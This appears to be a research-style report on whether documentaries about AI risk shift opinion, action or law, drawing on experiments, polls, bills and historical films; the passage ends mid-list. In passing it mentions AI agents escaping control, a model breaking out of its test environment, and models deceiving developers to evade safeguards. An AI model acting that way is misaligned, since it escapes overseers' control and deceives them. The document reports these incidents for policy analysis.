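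A reconstruction of a documented event is easier to check than a forecast, and it avoids part of the dispute over hype because viewers can be alarmed without accepting a prediction. It also makes the influence of *The AI Doc* harder to isolate. The Hugging Face intrusion came two months before that film reached Netflix, and *AI Gone Wild* followed four weeks after the Netflix release. If Americans became more worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, the intrusion itself is a more obvious explanation than either film.

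## Experiments with AI risk videos, talks and texts

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly used material much shorter than *The AI Doc*, such as news clips, articles, headlines and one public talk. They are still the closest thing to a direct test of how such a film might affect opinion. They are also relevant to a dispute among campaigners over whether to talk about extinction or only about harms people can already see, such as those to jobs and children.

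### News clips and articles

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise public awareness of existential risks, began testing how media coverage affects views of AI risk in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video and answered the same questions again. The first round had 500 American and Dutch participants in groups of 50. The material included a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's fears of AI and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and between 26% and 64% of each group moved AI up their list or added it.

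In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. A *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development who wanted to shut it down, raised the estimate of extinction the most, by 11 points. Another *Time* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, raised it by only about four points. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because 52% of the people who saw an item from *The Economist* moved AI up their list, compared with about 30% of those who saw Fox News. But the outlets' items carried different messages. One of the two Fox items showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, and it raised the estimate about as much as *The Economist* did.

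The second round also asked about policy. The share of participants who wanted AI companies to pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% before they saw the material to 39% afterwards. Support for a government moratorium, if the companies did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory. These are large changes in policy views, whereas *The Day After* hardly changed views on arms control. One likely reason is that some of the clips named the policy. Support for a pause was highest afterwards, at 54%, among people who had watched the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN or the psychologist Gary Marcus on CNBC, both of whom argued for a pause in the clips.

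Participants may also have been repeating what they had just heard. They answered the same question twice within minutes, with a warning in between, so they could easily guess which way the researchers hoped they would move. The Observatory had no control group to show how much answers shift for that reason alone, and it did not question the same people again later. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel. One commenter on the results pointed out that the panel's American members had mostly voted for Joe Biden.

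A poll by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives some idea of how much the missing control group matters. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments and then estimated it again. One argument was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI could contribute a lot to music production.

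In AI Impacts' test, the real arguments raised the average estimate of AI risk by about 1.3 points. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The decoy was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so many of the answers were probably noise or politeness. In an earlier poll of 40 people, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. *The AI Doc* gives optimists a long turn after the pessimists, so it could also lower its viewers' estimates, though the poll was too small to support a firm conclusion. AI Impacts itself calls the project small and scrappy.

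Studies get much higher figures when they ask people whether a text has changed them. In Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of 100 participants said that about three minutes with one of four short texts had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Twenty of the participants were friends and relatives. A story about humans gradually losing control did best, but the differences between the texts could have been due to chance. Howell's cinemagoers gave similar answers to a similar question, although their measured concern had barely changed.

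The Existential Risk Observatory has repeated its opening question with new samples of Americans, asking them to name three possible causes of human extinction. The share who named AI, unprompted, was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in a later survey in 2026. The Observatory tentatively attributes the last increase to faster AI progress and that summer's news of AI agents escaping control, and warns that its method is rough. Still, researchers who surveyed a film's viewers before and after it over the same months could have wrongly attributed that ten-point rise to the film.

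### An evening at Harvard

An hour-long live event resembles a documentary more than a three-minute clip does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Co-author Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

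Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous poll both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

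The median's jump to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the study used the middle of each range as its value. A few people moving from one range to the next can therefore shift the median by 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The question also told people to assume that nobody would intervene, so the 70% is not a forecast.

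Newcomers moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had never heard of the subject.

| Prior familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

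One would expect this pattern if people were learning something, because those who already knew the arguments had less to learn. It also agrees with Howell's finding that *The Age of Stupid* prompted more new action among the viewers who were doing least. But the poll asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, which would make the pattern look stronger than it was.

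Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. Agreement had little room to rise and reached 96% afterwards, but the share who agreed strongly went from 73% to 85%. Forty people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure to agree with a speaker who is still in the room. Soares was also assessing his own talk. The study had no control group and no later survey. It shows that an interested audience's views can shift by several points in an evening, but not whether the shift lasts.

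### Jobs and children, or extinction

Trippenbach's team, from the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, think campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would be most and which least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The jobs messages ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

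The method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they cannot rate everything highly. Each respondent saw a given message three or four times on average, always against different messages, which makes the ranking fairly reliable. But it is only a ranking, and it could look the same whether all 18 messages would have led people to protest or none would. Each theme also had few messages, so a single unpopular one about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

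People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues found evidence of this in their own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore be the most compelling and still not get people to attend a meeting. Messages about children may be the safer choice, since all three did well.

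Trippenbach's team offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The team concede that nobody has tested whether these mechanisms operate for AI in particular. They also consider *The Day After* a success, which is awkward for their argument because nuclear war is also an extinction threat. They reply that in 1983 many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This reply is reasonable, but the film was less successful than they suppose.

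Some critics of the AI industry, including Emily Bender, who called *The AI Doc* a vehicle for hype, object to extinction as a theme for a different reason. They argue that speculation about the future draws attention away from harms that AI is doing now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 from Britain. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across topics.

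Headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point in both experiments that used a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

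A person who reads about extinction does not usually stop caring about biased algorithms. Governments, however, might still spend their limited time and money on the more dramatic threat. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The control group is also less informative than it could be because its members read nothing, which differs from reading about AI in more than one way.

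These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Observatory and the Harvard study found that a warning raises people's estimate of the danger, at least for a few minutes. The Zurich experiments of Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that it lowers concern about something else. Trippenbach's team compared several warnings to see which one people would rather act on. Someone can think extinction more likely after reading about it, remain just as worried about deepfakes, and still choose a message about their children's safety as the one that would make them sign a petition. The Zurich results mean that talk of extinction is probably harmless to other causes, but not that extinction is a good choice of message for a campaign with only one chance to be heard.

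Research on conversations with AI chatbots suggests another reason the studies' results differ. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots increased the share of people who signed real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, by more than ten percentage points. But the chatbots' effects on people's opinions were not correlated with their effects on signing. If the same is true of films, measuring opinions would be a poor way to predict which film produces more campaigners.

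### Real incidents, fear and hope

The choice between discussing present harms and discussing extinction may partly be a question of which to present first. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious showed scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. Both rounds started with familiar problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, before turning to catastrophe.

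The first script Engagious tested argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings about future risks then no longer seemed like fearmongering.

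These focus groups had no control group, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it dropped the claim that AI makes people stupid, which AI users did not think applied to them. But the weakness of expert authority fits other results. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk. One reader suggested this was because it quoted experts who put the risk at about 5%, when the average participant had started at 24%. *The AI Doc* relies heavily on experts and chief executives, whereas Netflix's *AI Gone Wild* is about the intrusion, so this evidence suggests that *AI Gone Wild*, the shorter film, has the better material for persuading conservatives.

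The ranking by Trippenbach's team predates the intrusion by nine months. Loss of control was an abstract idea for most Americans then, and it may do better now that there is an example. A trial run since the intrusion could test this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, cites a newer trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. The trial randomised 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act on different AI harms, but it also predates the intrusion.

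Engagious also found that participants supported all six of its proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. A film might therefore win support for its makers' policies without persuading viewers that extinction is likely.

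Tone matters as well as subject. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or to a control group. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

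All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance. These readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work, and they found their article more credible. This would explain how a less frightening message can increase support for regulation as much as a more frightening one.

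The dissertation's explanations are less secure than its comparison of the articles, because the student could assign people to an article but not to an emotion. Existing trust in regulators may have made some people both more hopeful and more supportive of the agency. Each tone also had only one article, so some other difference in the writing could explain the results. The student admits to testing too many things. But the main result makes sense. Fear seems to be enough to make people want to stop something, while support for a regulator depends more on thinking it would be effective.

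### Does video add anything to text?

In the Observatory's first round, videos raised estimates of the risk by about five points more than articles did, which fits what film-makers tend to assume about video and print. But the videos and articles were different works by different people, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the medium from that of the content.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared political messages in video and in text. People were more likely to believe that an event had really happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

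*Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on foreign policy, compared a video made with generative AI, a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a summary of a few lines. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotions and the largest shifts in policy preferences, but it did no better than the plain long text and slightly worse than the text with images. All three longer versions beat the summary on nearly every measure.

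This suggests that the time people spend with a message matters more than the medium. The Observatory similarly found that longer articles tended to have more effect than shorter ones, and longer videos slightly more, with some exceptions. If so, a feature film would have an advantage over a news clip simply because it lasts 90 minutes or more. But these results may not apply to feature films, because the videos tested were short and none had a director like Daniel Roher. Longer videos can also fail to change behavior, as *Good For Us* lasted 20 minutes and did not change what people ate.

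Experiments also fail to measure video's main advantage, which is that people are more willing to watch a video than to read a long text. Researchers pay participants to read texts that they would hardly ever read at home. For example, few of the people who watched *The Social Dilemma* would have read a transcript of it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared two ways of using a chatbot to change people's minds. A single open conversation inside a survey moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had a tenth of that effect. The covert version would have shifted votes on the proposal by an estimated one percentage point, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Chatbots are not documentaries, but these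 results suggest that a rise measured minutes after a clip may overstate the effect the clip would have on people who came across it in an ordinary week.

### What a minute of viewing costs

Several YouTube channels now make long videos about AI risk, and their figures show what it costs to get people to watch. Abramovitch and Chen collected them in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), named after the charity evaluator GiveWell. They multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share that viewers typically watched, about a third, and then divided by what the channel had spent, including the value of the maker's time. For Robert Miles, the best-known maker of such videos, they estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million over ten years:

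$1,000,000 ÷ 31,600,000 ≈ 3 cents a minute.

They estimate that paying YouTube to promote an existing video costs about 12 cents per minute of viewing, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 13. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would cost 10. Miles's videos look cheap by comparison, especially since the figures for the alternatives exclude production costs.

Abramovitch and Chen's headline figure is much more favourable, at 150 to 300 minutes per dollar for good channels. They multiply viewing time by scores for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how far they themselves agree with that message. Miles's audience scores high partly because three people said his videos had led them to work on AI safety. Such viewers may well matter more than a thousand casual ones, but the scores are subjective, and the ranking depends on them.

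Even the raw data are uncertain. One creator complained that the list had understated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Using his numbers raised his score from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost estimate on the grounds that it included weeks of unpaid work. The same creator said that viewers of his podcasts watched about 12% of each one, so assuming that they watched a third would considerably overstate podcast viewing time.

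None of these figures measure whether watching the videos changes anything. Finding out would take a randomised trial of videos on AI. Bottan and Preuss, two economists at Cornell, planned one for June 2026 with 1,500 participants. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), their entry in a public register of trials, describes three groups. One watches a video on how technology can replace workers, another on how it can make them more productive, and a third on the Coase theorem, an economic result about bargaining. Everyone then answers questions about regulating AI and chooses whether to sign up for training in new skills. The design has a control group, which the Observatory's lacked, and records an action as well as opinions, but it concerns jobs, not extinction.

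## What the cases share and what they predict for AI films

Nobody has yet measured how *The AI Doc* affected its viewers, so forecasts for it or the next film about AI have to rely on older cases and on tests of shorter material. The table compares the six main films.

| Film | Reach | Belief | Salience | Action | Duration | Policy afterwards | Evidence that the film was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
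| *The Day After* | 80 to 100 million viewers | Gloomier about survival, no change on arms control | Rose | Little | Weeks | None traceable to the audience | Good on opinion, poor on Reagan |
| *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* | One city's station, plus national excerpts | Not measured | Thousands of calls to the station | Parents founded a lobby | Years | 1986 Act | Good on the lobby, weak on the Act |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | About 3.7 million US cinema tickets | Viewers more concerned, national polls unclear | Heavy news coverage | Offset sales up about 50% near cinemas, from a tiny base | About two months | None traced to the film | Good on offsets, weak on opinion |
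| *Gasland* | 1.4 to 3 million on HBO, plus screenings | Not measured | Searches jumped | Protests and meetings about 45% likelier after a screening | Two to four months | Local bans, some later overturned | Moderate on protests, weak on bans |
| *The Social Dilemma* | 38 million households, for two minutes or more | Not measured | Unclear | Anecdotes only | Unknown | Lawsuits and age limits, with better explanations | Very weak |
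| *The AI Doc* | About 106,000 US cinema tickets, at most 4.7 million Netflix views in two weeks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown | Too early | None yet |

A large audience did not make a law more likely. *The Day After* had by far the biggest audience and no law followed, while *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, which was followed by a law, began on a single Washington station. The evidence is also best where the stakes were lowest, because researchers could count carbon offsets and survey answers but have mostly had to rely on dates and testimony for laws.

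### What preceded a change in the law

Campaigners got decisions close to what they wanted after *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, *Gasland* and three smaller productions: *The Wolf Men*, the Wisconsin mining video and the Chapel Hill tenants' footage of their own homes. In most of these cases, somebody asked a specific body for a specific decision, such as a moratorium on mining or money for repairs.

A concrete demand is not enough without a decision-maker whom campaigners can influence. The nuclear freeze was a very concrete demand, with public support and a national movement behind it, but only the federal government could agree a freeze with Moscow, and Reagan opposed it. By contrast, a few dozen residents can put pressure on a town council by filling its meeting room, and the DPT parents found a sympathetic senator.

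Visible victims also make a film more persuasive, even when it blames the wrong cause. Viewers of *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* saw disabled children with their mothers, and viewers of *Gasland* saw Mike Markham's tap catch fire. Both films probably blamed the wrong cause in these scenes. By contrast, the worst consequences in *An Inconvenient Truth* lay in the future, and *The Social Dilemma* used actors to portray harm.

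The strength of the opposition probably matters most, because the evidence for it comes from comparing towns within a single case. Every town in New York could see the same film and copy its neighbours' bans, but towns near the proposed wells rarely passed one because landowners there stood to lose money. In the vaccine case, the manufacturers wanted a law as long as it limited lawsuits. Both campaigns succeeded where opponents had little to lose or something to gain.

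People who already knew the outcomes drew this pattern from a handful of films, and five conditions can explain almost any six outcomes. It is better treated as a guide to where to look than as a formula.

### The films nobody remembers

All of these films are well known, and some are well known because a law followed. Suppose campaigners release 1,000 films over a decade, each asking for a law, and 20 of those laws pass. People will remember those 20 films and perhaps ten others that drew huge audiences. Anyone who studies only the 30 remembered films will find that two thirds got the law they asked for, when the rate for all 1,000 is 2%. Some of the 20 laws would also have passed without the films. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise choose their models for AI campaigners from a few famous films.

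Calculating a base rate would mean listing every issue documentary released in some year, including the forgotten ones, and checking what became of each film's cause. In 2015 Vasi told the University of Iowa that few studies had looked at how documentaries affect collective behaviour, and that those had relied on anecdote.

Indirect evidence suggests that documentaries rarely change laws. The randomised trials of little-known videos about meat found almost no effect on average. Bills also usually fail, with or without a film. The law firm Steptoe's tracker (2025) listed only one enacted federal AI law at the end of 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A reasonable guess is that an ordinary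 issue documentary has at most a 2% or 3% chance of making a real difference to a national law, and a better chance at the town or state level.

### What Americans already think about AI

Many Americans already hold the opinions a film about AI risk would try to give them. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March. It found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years and 17% expected a positive one. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much.

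The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,241 of the same people again in June and July. The table combines the two waves, from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with two other polls that repeated their questions.

| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the country | Annenberg | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 68% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
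| Oppose new data centres in own area | Annenberg | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator | 60% (Dec 2025) | 66% (Oct 2026) |

Only one of the three changes Annenberg measured, the one on data centres, was statistically significant. *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas a week after the first wave ended, but the survey could not show whether the film had an effect. With roughly 106,000 tickets sold among some 267 million adults, a panel of 1,241 would include an average of 0.5 people who had seen it in a cinema.

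The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

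Opinion this lopsided limits what persuasion can do. If 68% of a film's viewers already think the government has done too little, only 32% can change their minds. Suppose the film wins over one in ten of them, which would be a good result. Agreement among viewers then rises by 3.2 points. If one adult in 20 watches, the national figure rises by

0.05 × 3.2 ≈ 0.16 points,

about a twentieth of Annenberg's margin of error. Had only 30% agreed to begin with, the same film would have gained seven points among its viewers.

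A film has more room to change how much AI matters to people. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found growing demand for the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy. Of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who worried about human survival, nearly half were only "somewhat" concerned. A film could move some of them to "very concerned", or get people who already agree to call their representative.

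Opinion is less settled on two questions. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own, so a film about loss of control still has people to persuade. Opposition to data centres rose 12 points in four months while general views did not change, which shows that views on something specific and local can shift quickly. But the opponents Quinnipiac polled in March mainly cited electricity costs and water use, which have little to do with the dangers in *The AI Doc*.

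### The policies a film could affect

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though a Senate draft reported in September would have overridden them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

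Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest. It sets no binding federal safety standards and would rely on licensed outside organisations to check developers' work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the version introduced in July required developers to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for that version. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version.

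Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that bars the release of an advanced model until the government approves it. Like Trahan, Schiff would leave the testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest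 problem.

All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then take control, and sponsors will have to start again under a president who opposes slowing AI down and can veto whatever Congress passes.

Sponsors and campaigners mostly explain their urgency by pointing to events. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had moved her to support legislation, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, one of FRONTIER's Republican sponsors, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointed to rogue agents and to executives' own warnings. He published the piece on 13 September, two days before *The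 AI Doc* reached Netflix. On the day of the Netflix release, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that two senators were already pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. The autumn's push for legislation therefore began before the film reached Netflix.

A film released now would have a specific request to pass on to viewers, which *The AI Doc* lacked in March. In September a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards (letter published by ARI, 2026). That supplies the concrete demand and the organisations. The decision-makers are harder to reach than a town council, but viewers can also appeal to state governments. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks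 and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House also acts without Congress, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that its supposedly voluntary reviews of new models already amount to licensing.

### Is AI a different kind of case?

Campaigners can reasonably object that AI films have advantages none of the older films had. Alarming news about AI keeps arriving, AI companies themselves warn of danger, and public opinion has not yet divided firmly along party lines.

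The news seems to have made people think about AI more, judging by the Existential Risk Observatory's repeated surveys. Yet answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good hardly changed between March and September, a period that included the Hugging Face intrusion. *The Day After* likewise increased attention but changed opinions little. Steady news could still help an AI film by reminding viewers of it every few weeks, before its effect fades, which nothing did for *The Day After*. It could equally leave the film with little to add.

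The AI companies' warnings are a difference from the earlier cases. The gas industry financed a rebuttal of *Gasland*, whereas leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Schiff's article suggests that this matters to legislators. It probably matters less to the public, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in these leaders. An industry that wants regulation may also fight a particular clause, as the vaccine makers did over lawsuits. If AI companies did the same, the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would be the obvious target.

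Democrats and Republicans rate the risk of AI about equally, but they differ more on its pace and on regulation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. But *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in September 2026, a gap of 22 points. Annenberg's summer wave found the same gap on regulation, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

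Those last figures are almost the same as the shares who saw solid evidence of global warming in June 2006, when 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did. Within two years, the Republican share had dropped to 49%. The questions are too different for this to be a prediction. It is also encouraging that, unlike global warming, AI is not identified with either party, and 39% of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither to handle it. Still, Democrats are about to run Congress and will have good reason to make AI safety their issue before the 2028 election.

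### Forecasts, step by step

The probabilities here are for a feature documentary about catastrophic AI risk released in 2027. They are judgements based on few cases, and each one after the first assumes that the previous step went well.

There is roughly a four in five chance that fewer than five million Americans will watch the film in its first three months. The closest precedent is *The AI Doc*, which had an Oscar-winning director and famous interviewees but a modest audience. The forecast won't hold if the film gets the promotion that Netflix gave *The Social Dilemma* or comes out in the same week as a serious incident.

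**Belief.** If five million people do watch, a randomised comparison would probably find that viewers' estimates of the danger are two to seven points higher right after the film, and that more than half of this gain disappears within three months. Estimates rose by amounts near the top of that range after the Harvard talk and the Observatory's clips, but these rises were measured without a control group. The predicted fading is based on *The Age of Stupid*. A film that gives optimists equal time could leave viewers' estimates unchanged or lower them.

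The film is very likely (around 85%) to cause a jump in searches and news coverage, because *Gasland* did so with a smaller audience. The jump is unlikely to last two months. The film has perhaps a one in ten chance of giving AI a lasting place among the problems voters care about most, and even then its effect would be hard to separate from that of the news.

**Action.** *An Inconvenient Truth* led to about one extra carbon offset for every 500 viewers. At that rate, five million viewers would produce 10,000 quick actions, such as signatures or messages to a representative. This could be a serious underestimate, since offsets cost money and signatures are free. Sustained organising will depend on local groups that show the film and have something to ask for. This favours a film about data centres, because groups can ask their council to refuse permission, as councils did with fracking. But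 a company refused in one town can build in another, and blocking a data centre does not make AI models safer.

Congress has perhaps a one in four chance of requiring safety tests for frontier models by the end of 2027, and a film would change that by a percentage point or two at most. Incidents, the president and the companies will matter far more. A film could have more influence on the contents of a law that was coming anyway, as *DPT: Vaccine Roulette* probably did by bringing together parents who then helped to write one. The most likely equivalent for AI is a group of families harmed by chatbots who press for AI companies to be held liable. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that a group created or greatly enlarged by a film will get a recognisable provision into federal law by the end of 2028. It might instead win a separate law on chatbots and children, which would not reduce catastrophic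 risk.

The film itself is unlikely (5% to 10%) to turn Republicans against regulation, because people rarely harden their views when they hear an opposing argument. The chance would be considerably higher if a prominent Democrat presented the film, as Al Gore did with *An Inconvenient Truth*. Republican support could also fall for reasons unrelated to the film, and the film's critics would then blame it for a split that party politics had caused.

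## How to measure the influence of an AI documentary

National polls will almost certainly miss the effect of the next AI documentary, even if it has one. Suppose 4% of adults watch it, the share who had seen *An Inconvenient Truth* after a month, and 10% of those viewers change their minds. National opinion then moves by

0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points.

Polls differ by more than that through chance alone. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error. For the difference between two polls of 1,300 people, on a question that splits the public evenly, it is

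√(0.25 ÷ 1,300 + 0.25 ÷ 1,300) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points.

A change here has to be at least about 4 points, twice the standard error, to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a change of 0.4 points would take two polls of about 245,000 people each.

Real polls are even less precise, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population. After weighting, each of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two AI surveys was about as precise as a simple random sample of 800 people. Interviewing the same people twice cut the margin of error on Annenberg's measured changes by about a fifth, but the surveys were still far too imprecise to detect a shift of 0.4 points.

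Comparing viewers with non-viewers in a single poll doesn't work either. A poll of 1,300 people would include about 52 viewers, so their answers would have a margin of error of 14 points. Those viewers would also have chosen to watch, so their attitudes may have differed from non-viewers' before they saw the film.

### An encouragement design

Researchers could measure the influence of an AI documentary with an encouragement design. They would randomly choose some people to invite or pay to watch the film, then compare that whole group with everyone else in the study, whether or not each person watched.

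1. Recruit a panel of adults for a series of surveys on current affairs, without mentioning a film about AI.
2. Ask everyone about AI and several unrelated subjects.
3. A few weeks later, draw lots. Offer half of the panel money to watch the AI documentary, and offer the other half the same money to watch a placebo film, which is equally long but about something else.
4. Ask viewers of each film a few factual questions about it, to check that they watched.
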